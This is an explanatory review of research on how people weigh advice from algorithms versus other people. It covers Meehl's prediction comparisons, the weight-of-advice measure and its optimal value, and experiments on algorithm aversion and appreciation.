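# Advice from algorithms and advice from people: how the source changes human decisions

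## Taking advice and how reliance on it is measured

People often get a recommendation before they make a judgement. A doctor sees a risk score, a manager sees a sales forecast, and a student reads a chatbot's answer. Researchers call the source the adviser, and they study how much the advice changes the person's decision. The adviser may be another person or an algorithm, which in this field means any computed source of advice, from a formula with two variables to a large language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose). The same recommendation can have a different effect depending on whether people believe it came from a person or an algorithm. In some experiments they give an algorithm's advice less weight than a person's, and in others they give it more. In some settings they follow a machine even when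 evidence they can plainly see contradicts it.

We can't tell whether these reactions are mistakes without knowing how good algorithms' advice usually is and how people treat advice from each other.

### Statistical rules against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert looks over the facts and forms an impression. In the statistical method, the facts go into a fixed formula or table, which a clerk can apply.

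One of Meehl's cases came from the Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each paroled prisoner, such as his crime and his age, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. According to the extracts from Meehl's book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76 per cent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count. The psychiatrists left some doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered every prisoner.

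Another study, from the University of Minnesota, compared student counsellors' predictions of first-term grades with those of an equation that used only school record and aptitude-test score. The counsellors had both numbers, plus more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with the actual grades for men and 0.69 for women, while the equation's correlated 0.45 and 0.70.

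Meehl found 16 to 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the statistical prediction was about as good as the expert's or better. Later research gave similar results. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 64, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was at least roughly as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. In most of the studies the expert had all the information used in the formula and more, which favoured the expert. The full report of the same analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found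 the formula about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

These margins are not overwhelming, and in nearly half of the studies a person who ignored the formula would have lost little or nothing. But when one method did clearly better, it was almost always the formula, and the expert usually costs more. A habit of rejecting formulas would therefore tend to produce worse judgments at a higher cost.

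The box score compares the formula with an expert working alone, but in practice the expert usually sees the formula's output before deciding. One of Meehl's studies came close to this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen, and even when they knew the formula's prediction, their own forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's (the difference was on the border of statistical significance). Yet counsellors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table. So the advice helped, but the counsellors lost part of its value by adjusting it. Measuring that loss requires measuring how far people move their estimates toward the advice.

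### The judge–advisor system

The standard experiment, called the judge–advisor system, goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The judge, who makes the decision, gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter can compare the two answers to see what the advice changed.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version of the experiment with 30 students in Jerusalem. Working at a computer, each student estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. The computer then repeated the questions, showing the student's first estimate next to an adviser's, and the student typed a final estimate. The computer had drawn the adviser's estimates at random from the answers of 50 earlier participants. The students did not learn the correct answers during the experiment. They earned a small bonus for each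 estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

The usual measure of what they did with it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is how far a judge moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A judge who starts at 100, is advised 150 and ends at 120 has moved 20 out of a possible 50, a weight of 0.4. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

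This measure suits tasks with numerical answers because it can register small shifts. But if the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the advice may well have made the judge more confident. If the two are very close, a trivial revision produces a large weight. Some judges move away from the advice, which makes the ratio negative. Researchers usually count those cases as zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this biases the average towards finding that people take advice. The problem is normally small. In Yaniv's experiment, over 95 per cent of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice.

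An average weight can also mislead about what individuals do. The mean is 0.4 if every judge moves four tenths of the way toward the advice, but also if four in ten adopt the advice completely and the other six ignore it.

### How much weight advice deserves

Yaniv's sample screen shows why advice can help even when the adviser knows no more than the judge. The judge estimated that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser estimated 1830. It opened in 1869, so the judge was 36 years too late and the adviser 39 years too early. Because their errors were in opposite directions, the midpoint of their estimates, between 1867 and 1868, is much closer to the correct date than either estimate.

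That will not happen every time, but one can work out what to do on average. Call the true value T. The judge's first estimate is T + e₁ and the advice is T + e₂. Assume that neither error leans high or low in the long run (the estimates are unbiased) and that one error gives no clue to the other (they are independent). If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the final estimate has the error (1 − w)e₁ + we₂. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely errors scatter, is then

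(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂²

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors and σ₂ that of the adviser's. To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to w to zero: −2(1 − w)σ₁² + 2wσ₂² = 0. Solving for w gives

best weight = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The best weight for the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and the adviser's error variances. The less reliable the judge, the more the advice should count. If the judge and adviser are equally reliable, the best weight is 0.5, which is where the common benchmark of equal weighting comes from.

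Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the adviser's 10. The best weight on the advice is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, which gives a combined estimate whose error has a standard deviation of about 8.9, better than either alone. If the judge gives the advice a weight of only 0.3, the standard deviation is 14.3, which is better than ignoring the advice (20) but worse than copying it (10). The table shows the same calculations for two other advisers.

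| Typical error of the adviser (judge: 20) | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at weight 0.5 | Error at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 18.4 |

A judge who always gives advice a weight of 0.3 loses very little accuracy when the adviser is no better than the judge, but loses a lot when the adviser is much better. Meehl's studies suggest that a good formula can be that much better than a human judge.

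If judge and adviser rely on the same evidence, their errors will tend to point the same way and averaging will cancel less of them. In the example with 20 and 10, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the best weight on the advice to 1, so the judge's own estimate adds nothing. Averaging also can't remove a bias that both share. The judge has to guess the two variances, but Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculated that over a sizeable range of differences in ability, weighting with some error still beats plain averaging, and beats picking one of the two estimates by a wider margin.

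### How far people discount advice from other people

In Yaniv's experiment, the mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had an average below 0.5. The advice came from people much like the students, so 0.5 is a fair benchmark. Psychologists call this underweighting of advice egocentric discounting. By the formula above, a judge who gives an equally good adviser's estimate a weight of 0.27 still gets about three quarters of the available improvement. This fits Yaniv's finding that advice made the students more accurate, but less so than it could have.

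According to Yaniv, judges in Harvey and Fischer's (1997) experiment, reported in *Taking advice*, moved about 20 to 30 per cent of the way toward the adviser's estimate. They gave more weight to advisers with more experience than themselves, but even experienced judges gave a little weight to novices' advice, apparently because they did not like to refuse help outright. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people responded to the quality of advice but discounted good and poor advice alike, and that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) discussed discounting at length in their review of the field, *Advice taking and decision-making*, and called for meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) once enough data had accumulated.

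Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), meaning that people moved 39 per cent of the way towards the advice on average. What participants knew about the adviser made the most difference. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. With a neutral description, the weight was 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. The judges' age, gender and culture had no detectable effect, though very few of the samples included children or old people.

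The figure of 0.39 is probably somewhat too high. Tests for publication bias suggested that some studies that found low weights were never published, and correcting for this lowered the weight for apparently good advisers from 0.48 to 0.41. The figure is also not a purely human baseline, because the meta-analysis's definition of advice did not exclude algorithms. It also reflects a narrow kind of encounter, since in 111 of the 129 samples the judge dealt with the adviser through a computer, usually without knowing who the adviser was.

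Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own answer seems better supported. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, and they did. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring as a second mechanism, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust too little. Neither explanation depends on the adviser being human, so both would apply equally to advice from a formula.

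There is some disagreement about whether discounting advice is a fault. One thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, grants that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that they bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting too easily can do serious harm. This is a plausible account of where the habit comes from, but discounting still leaves people worse off when the advice is honest and better than their own guess.

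An experimenter who finds that people give a superior algorithm a weight of 0.3 has shown that they underuse it, but not that they mind its being an algorithm, since they might have given a person's advice the same weight. Yaniv cites an early case in which forecasters weighted their own predictions above statistical ones, and he groups it with the evidence on discounting advice in general. Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a person or on oneself although the algorithm does as well or better. An experiment can therefore show that this is a reaction to machines only if it includes a human adviser for comparison.

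### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers measure reliance on an adviser in different ways. Some let participants choose an adviser before seeing any advice, and some ask participants to rate their trust in the adviser. Others compute the weight of advice, which is how far participants move from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Tasks with two possible answers have no such distance, so researchers count how often participants switch to the adviser's answer when it differs from their first answer.

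Asking people to choose between advisers exaggerates small differences in preference. If everyone slightly prefers a human adviser, everyone picks the human, and the result looks like total rejection of the algorithm. If the same people were given the algorithm's advice, they might move nearly as far towards it as towards a human's. In most laboratory studies, participants have no say in whether they receive advice, as Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*.

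Ratings can also differ from behaviour. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said they would choose an adviser mainly for competence, but then tended to seek out advisers who had expressed warm feelings towards them. Some researchers prefer to infer trust from behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the weight of advice as a continuous measure of trust, which gives more information than a yes-or-no question. But the weight of advice reflects more than trust. According to *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, discounting depends on both trust in the advice and the judge's confidence in the first answer. A judge who trusts an adviser a great deal but is sure of the first answer will barely change it.

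Switching is the coarsest of the four measures. Someone whose confidence in an answer falls from 90 to 55 per cent after hearing the adviser has been influenced a lot, but doesn't count as having switched. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded both switching and confidence. In their first experiment, students discussed reasoning questions with a language model that had been right in either all or only half of the earlier conversations. The model with the perfect record moved their confidence about 14 points further, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). The difference in switching between the same 84 people missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086), so a reader who saw only the switches might have concluded that the record made no difference.

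None of these measures is enough by itself to judge whether a person was right to rely on the adviser. In a numerical task, researchers can compare the weight the person gave the advice with the best weight, if they know the errors of both the person and the adviser, but yes-or-no tasks need separate benchmarks.

### Testing the source and nothing else

To find out whether the source itself matters, an experimenter has to give two groups the same advice and change only the source label, which is what participants hear about who or what produced it. If one group instead gets advice from a real algorithm and the other from real people, the first group may move further toward the advice because the algorithm's estimates are better. Those estimates may also be closer to the participants' own, and Yaniv found that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their first estimate. Some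 researchers build the same-advice requirement into the definition of aversion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, quotes a definition that counts people as averse only if they discount a computer's advice more heavily than a human's when the advice is otherwise identical.

A difference between labels can still arise because people believe algorithms are less able, or because they believe algorithms are equally able but dislike using them. Antoniou's model separates these two explanations. An evaluator sees a piece of work, gets an imperfect impression s of its quality, and combines it with a prior belief μ about the quality that kind of source usually produces. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality is a weighted average of μ and s, with more weight on whichever is more precise. The evaluator approves the work if its expected quality exceeds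 c, a term for distaste towards the source. As the impression becomes more precise, μ has less influence, but c does not change. Aversion that disappears once people can judge quality for themselves therefore came from belief, while aversion that persists suggests distaste.

Antoniou then asked online participants to judge answers to five economic questions, supposedly from human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not favour the human answers, so there was no aversion to explain. A belief in favour of algorithms and a distaste for them could have cancelled out, though Antoniou saw no sign of this in the data. Participants were also marking someone else's answers, so the result may not carry over to tasks where people revise their own. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites earlier work in which people adjusted less towards the same information when it was labelled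 as statistical rather than human.

The wording of the human label also matters. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the weight people gave to advice varied with the description of the adviser alone, from 0.32 to 0.48. An algorithm whose advice gets a weight of 0.42 would look favoured when compared with "another participant" but disfavoured when compared with "an expert".

A label experiment cannot capture what real algorithms do differently from people. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed questions by text message with either a language model or another participant, and each adviser argued in its own words. Participants trusted the model's advice 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. This comparison helps predict which adviser will sway people in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of the source, because the model may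 have argued better. In another experiment by the same team, conversation with a model persuaded people far more than a bare statement of its answer, an advantage that a label experiment using bare answers would miss. To separate the effect of the source from that of the arguments, an experimenter would have to present both human-written and model-written arguments under each label.

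## Algorithm aversion: rejecting an algorithm that would do better

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for at least three claims: that people choose a less accurate human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, that they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same error, and that they prefer a human adviser even when the algorithm performs equally well. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, someone who prefers human advisers may still switch to an algorithm that is clearly better, and someone who at first trusts an algorithm more than a person may drop it after one bad forecast.

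*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularised the term and applied it to people who choose a human forecaster even though algorithms forecast more accurately. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) uses it to mean that people lose more trust after an algorithm errs than after a person does. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* has a table of definitions, one of which calls discounting automated advice "irrational" and so makes it a mistake by definition.

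Some researchers use the term even more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, coded every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was about 45 per cent in both samples. The paper warns that participants may simply have been confident in their first answers, in which case the rejections would be ordinary egocentric discounting.

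### Betting on a forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played an admissions officer. They predicted the class percentile of real former business students from eight facts about each, such as work experience, admission-test score and interview quality. The percentile combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and success at work two years later. The experimenters told all participants that thoughtful analysts had built a model for the same task, using the same facts about hundreds of past students.

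The experimenters then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results. Another made their own forecasts for 15 students and saw the true results. A third group did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then completed ten paid rounds, earning $1 for each estimate within 5 percentiles of the true result. Before starting these rounds, participants chose whether their own estimates or the model's would count in all ten.

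In Study 3b, 1,036 people recruited online did a different task. They predicted where US states ranked, from 1 to 50, in number of departing airline passengers, using five facts such as the state's population rank and its number of major airports. After ten practice rounds, they made one paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. The table gives the share who bet on the model in each study. The counts come from *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which re-analyzed the original data and matched the published statistics.

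| What participants had seen | Student task: chose the model | Airline task: chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Only their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Only the model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Most people who had not seen the model perform chose it over their own judgment, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of algorithms. Most of those who had seen it perform chose their own judgment instead. Seeing their own errors did not make people similarly less willing to bet on themselves.

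Participants who chose their own estimates over the model's gave up money on average. In the student task, the model was off by about 22 percentiles and participants by about 27, so the model would have earned them $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own estimates. In the airline task, the model was off by about 4 ranks and participants by about 8, so average earnings were 49 cents with the model and 30 cents with their own estimates.

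The other three studies ruled out some narrower explanations. In Study 2, 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts in the student task, and the experimenters varied the payment rule. Participants avoided the model under every rule, most strongly when any estimate within 20 percentiles earned the dollar. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves but didn't change their confidence in the model. Study 3a was a smaller version of the airline study, with 410 people. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so a wish to rely on one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

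All five studies support the claim that people choose a worse forecaster over a better one, at least after they have seen the better one make mistakes. The result was weakest in Study 3a, where the drop in choosing the model was not statistically significant among participants who had watched it beat them (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b, a larger version of 3a, partly because similar studies they had run before 3a had given weaker results.

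### Did people judge the model's errors more harshly?

The evidence that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in people comes mainly from ratings on a five-point scale. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only their own, but this difference could easily be chance. Although the human made larger errors, confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4, while confidence in the model fell significantly in all four studies that tested this.

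However, these studies did not show people the same error from both sources, and people had expected more of the model to begin with. In Study 1, people who had not seen the model perform estimated that it would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47 per cent of the time. People who had watched only the model estimated 28 per cent. The true figure, calculated from the average bonus, was about 18 per cent, so losing confidence in the model made people's estimates more accurate.

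In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to rank 17 right themselves. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen only their own forecasts expected to get 8 right. Both expectations were about half the control group's, so on this measure people judged the model no more harshly than themselves. Both were still far too high, since the model actually got 6 right and people got 2.

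Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, came closer to a direct test. According to Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans*, 160 students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms over 14 rounds, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. The students reported equal trust in the two advisers at the start. Halfway through, the adviser gave bad advice. Many of the students with the computer then ignored its advice, while those with the human were much more forgiving. Prahl and Van Swol did not replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster after an error, but it counts against a general preference for human advice.

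The harsher reaction to algorithms' errors may depend on what people are used to. Tariq (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, reports two studies with 1,199 participants, who judged errors in written scenarios. Participants judged an algorithm's error more harshly than a person's when the description said that humans conventionally made such decisions. The difference shrank a great deal or disappeared when the description said that algorithms conventionally made them. If the same is true of real decisions, some of the aversion that researchers measured in 2015 should fade as it becomes normal for algorithms to make them.

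What happens after an error also matters, and participants in Dietvorst's studies never saw the model correct one. In *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic* (Sun and Cryder, 2020), participants judged a person and an algorithm that both made the same error and then corrected it. They continued to trust the algorithm but lost confidence in the person. A second study, with 761 people and hypothetical scenarios from six domains, gave consistent results.

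### When performance is equal, or nearly so

None of the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants a model and a human of equal accuracy. The closest evidence comes from participants who said they were equally confident in both, most of whom bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. In Study 1, people who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated on average that the model's would be within 5 percentiles 37 per cent of the time and their own 32 per cent of the time, yet more than three quarters of them bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after choosing, so the figures may not match what they believed when they chose, but beliefs about accuracy don't seem to explain the whole decision. In the terms of Antoniou's model, this looks like distaste for the source, or a liking for one's own work.

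An experiment by Germann and Merkle (2023), which Antoniou cites as the first incentivised test in economics, found no aversion when the choice was between an algorithm and another person. Students in Mannheim decided whether an algorithm or a human fund manager would invest for them. The manager in each session was the participant who scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. The manager and the algorithm each chose repeatedly between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was in either a good state, with a 70 per cent chance of paying €5, or a bad state, with a 30 per cent chance. The algorithm used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each state after every payment, and bought whichever asset had the higher expected return. The students saw every decision and outcome, and could switch between the manager and the algorithm after each block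 of six investments.

When the algorithm and the manager charged the same fee, 56 per cent of students chose the algorithm at the start. The share fell to 44 per cent by the fourth and fifth blocks, then rose to 63 per cent in the last two. Over the experiment, the algorithm earned an average of 58 cents more per block than the manager. Students reacted somewhat more strongly when the algorithm did worse than the manager than when it did better. This difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size can't rule out a modest one.

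Two features of this design probably led more students to choose the algorithm. Students could not choose to invest for themselves, which removed the most attractive alternative in the earlier studies. They also kept receiving evidence and could change their minds, whereas participants in Dietvorst's studies made one choice after 10 or 15 examples. If Germann and Merkle had stopped after the fourth block, their results would have looked more like people abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

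### Proposed causes

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, sort the proposed causes into three groups. Some concern people's needs, such as a wish for control, moral qualms, fear of losses and attachment to habits. Others concern technology in general, such as discomfort with innovation or not understanding how an algorithm works. The rest concern the task, including confidence in a particular human expert and doubt that an algorithm can consider everything relevant. The survey is useful as a list of hypotheses, but many entries rest on everyday examples, such as naming a child or planning a holiday. Experiments have tested some of the causes much better than others.

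One well-known proposed explanation for algorithm aversion is that people think an algorithm neglects what is unique about them. Longoni and colleagues (2019) studied this belief in medicine, where a patient may accept that a program is accurate for most people but doubt that it is accurate for her. If this belief makes patients reluctant to use the program, telling them that it considers their individual characteristics should reduce that reluctance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists this approach among the known ways to reduce aversion, citing Longoni and colleagues.

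Concern about individual treatment does not seem to fully explain the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Their participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but did not think so about states in the airline task. Although an airline forecast gives nobody a reason to feel overlooked, people who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it. The drop was about 15 percentage points, compared with 40 in the student task. Concern about individual treatment could explain part of that difference, but the two studies also differed in their participants, their payment and the size of the model's advantage.

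Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers also tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they believe, often falsely, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. This belief would explain why an error damages an algorithm's reputation more than a person's. If a person can improve, a past error is a weaker guide to their next forecast. Participants in four of Dietvorst's studies rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice.

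The participants were right that the model in those studies would not improve, since it was a fixed formula. But they hardly improved either. In Study 2 they missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles over 15 rounds with feedback, and by 28.6 over the next ten.

People might reject an algorithm they believe to be better because they want control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. The earlier studies also hint at this. Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger (Study 4) than when it was themselves (Study 1). Their confidence ratings do not explain the difference. In all four groups, participants who compared the model with themselves had more confidence in it, relative to the human forecaster, than those who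 compared it with a stranger. Something other than expected accuracy seems to have drawn participants to their own forecasts, though Dietvorst and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons across experiments.

The effect of concern about responsibility is less clear because it can lead people either to reject an algorithm or to follow it. Antoniou cites an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) in which people were reluctant to delegate moral decisions to a machine. Sunstein and Gaffe give bail decisions and medical treatment as examples where people may object to a machine deciding at all. But they also describe an employee who follows an algorithm's projection to avoid personal blame if it is wrong.

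Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers forgave a brand more readily when an algorithm had caused the failure than when a person had. Consumers saw the algorithm as having less of a mind, so they held it less responsible. They were less forgiving when the algorithm had human features, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task. Forgiving the brand is different from wanting to rely on the algorithm again.

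Another proposed explanation comes from work by Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), which Antoniou describes as suggesting that people become less sensitive to each additional unit of error as errors grow. If one forecaster always misses by 10, and another is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 the other half, the first is more accurate, with an average error of 10 rather than 12. But someone who feels that a miss of 24 is hardly worse than a miss of 10 will prefer the second, who has a chance of being exactly right. This could lead people to choose human judgment because it is more variable. The explanation doesn't fit the 2015 results very well, because in Study 3b every group thought the model was more likely than they were to give a perfect forecast. Even among participants who believed this, 55 per cent of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of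 those who had not.

### Is aversion a mistake?

Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish three situations. If algorithms generally do better than people at a task, rejecting them appears to be a serious mistake. If nobody knows which does better, it may or may not be one, and if people do better, they are right to be averse. Even in the clearest case Sunstein and Gaffe write "appears to be", because there might be a good reason to prefer a human judge on a particular occasion. The argument that someone makes a mistake by rejecting an algorithm needs three premises:

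1. The algorithm is more accurate than the person on the cases at hand.
2. The person has good grounds to know this.
3. Accuracy is all the person wants from the decision.

An algorithm that is more accurate on average may be less accurate in a particular case if the person deciding has information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose an admissions officer learns that an applicant's poor grades date from a year of serious illness. The model's average accuracy over hundreds of applicants is then a poor guide to its accuracy for this one, and the officer may be right to depart from its forecast.

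Having information that an algorithm lacks is a good reason to overrule it on particular occasions, but a much weaker reason to reject it in advance for every case. In Meehl's comparisons, experts with extra information seldom did better than the formula. In Dietvorst's student task, participants had the same eight facts as the model. In the airline task, participants may have known more about air travel than the five facts included, but their errors were still nearly twice the model's.

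People outside the laboratory often lack the evidence to know that an algorithm is better than they are. Few keep a record of their own forecasts, so they have little to compare with the algorithm's visible mistakes. Some of Dietvorst's participants were in a similar position. The control group had only the experimenters' description of the model, and the group that saw only the model's forecasts learned that it missed by more than 20 percentiles on average. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread from 0 to 100, answering "50" every time would give an average error of 25, only slightly worse than the model. Participants who didn't know that their own errors averaged 27 could reasonably have thought they would beat it.

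Ignorance is less likely to explain the choices of people who saw both sets of forecasts, since 83 per cent of them across the five studies saw the model do better. In the student task this evidence was fairly weak, because the average difference was small compared with the variation between participants. The sample sizes that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply that about a third of this group in Study 1 had not seen the model do better. The case for calling the choice a mistake is strongest in Study 3b, where about 90 per cent had seen the model do better, usually by a wide margin, and 58 per cent of the group still bet on their own forecasts. Better information may not be enough to prevent this mistake. Antoniou cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) in which information about an algorithm's performance made people rely on it more, though still less than they should have.

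People may also want things other than accuracy. A defendant may want a judge who can listen to him and give reasons. A driver may ignore a navigation app because she enjoys finding her own way, and an investor may like picking stocks. If an algorithm serves only one of a person's aims, rejecting it can be sensible even when it forecasts better. In Dietvorst's first study, backing their own judgment cost the participants who preferred it an average of 40 cents, so their choice may have been reasonable.

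But an aim justifies giving up accuracy only if it is worth the loss, and Germann and Merkle's experiment tested how much students would pay for the manager they preferred. Before the first block, 13 per cent preferred the human manager at an extra fee of €1, and 6 per cent at an extra €2. Similar shares preferred the algorithm when it was the more expensive option (15 and 5 per cent). A block typically earned around €19, so few students cared enough about who managed their money to give up even a tenth of the return. People might pay far more to have a human decide about their bail or surgery, but we can't learn how much from an investment experiment.

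Rejecting a better algorithm is also harder to justify when the worse decisions harm other people. The driver who enjoys choosing her own route loses her own time, but when an admissions officer prefers his own forecasts to a more accurate model's, most of the harm falls on the applicants, and his enjoyment of the work is a poor reason to impose it on them.

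## Algorithm appreciation, and what decides between the two reactions

Most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen any of the model's forecasts were willing to bet on it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) studied people in this position, who know nothing about an algorithm's record. They moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore called this algorithm appreciation. Because it compares responses to an algorithm's advice with responses to other people's advice, it doesn't imply that people give the algorithm as much weight as it deserves or trust it more than themselves.

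### The same advice under two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again, with a chance to win $10 for accuracy. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. The man weighed 164 pounds. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, Logg and colleagues could truthfully describe the figure in two ways. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, while the others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates.

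The next two experiments used tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In one, participants saw the chart history of ten songs and forecast each song's position in that week's Billboard Hot 100. In the other, they read a description of a man called Mike or a woman called Julia, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Mike or Julia would find this person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers. A fourth experiment repeated the weight task with students, but this time the advice labeled as human was described as coming from only one other participant.

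| Task | Participants | Human label | Weight under the human label | Weight under the algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight from a photograph, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

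The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by 0.12 to 0.16 each time. Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers in the field the materials for the romantic attraction task and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite, with participants giving the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

The results do not show that participants liked algorithms. In the song and attraction tasks, participants learned only that "an algorithm" had made the estimate, so they may have imagined a program with far better data than a crowd of strangers has. Antoniou would class this as a belief about ability, not a taste for the source. The first experiment gave participants less reason to believe this, because they read that the algorithm worked from earlier participants' guesses, but the effect was about the same size.

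Participants also gave the algorithm too little weight. The average of hundreds of guesses contains much less random error than one person's guess, so its best weight is close to 1. Logg and colleagues tested this directly with 671 people and another visual estimation task. Some received the estimate of one person, drawn at random from 314, and the others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, about half of the best weight of 0.5. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34, but this fell further short, at about a third of the best weight.

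### Where the effect shrank

The preference for algorithms was no weaker when people chose directly between advisers. When Logg and colleagues let 52 students choose between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 39 chose the algorithm's.

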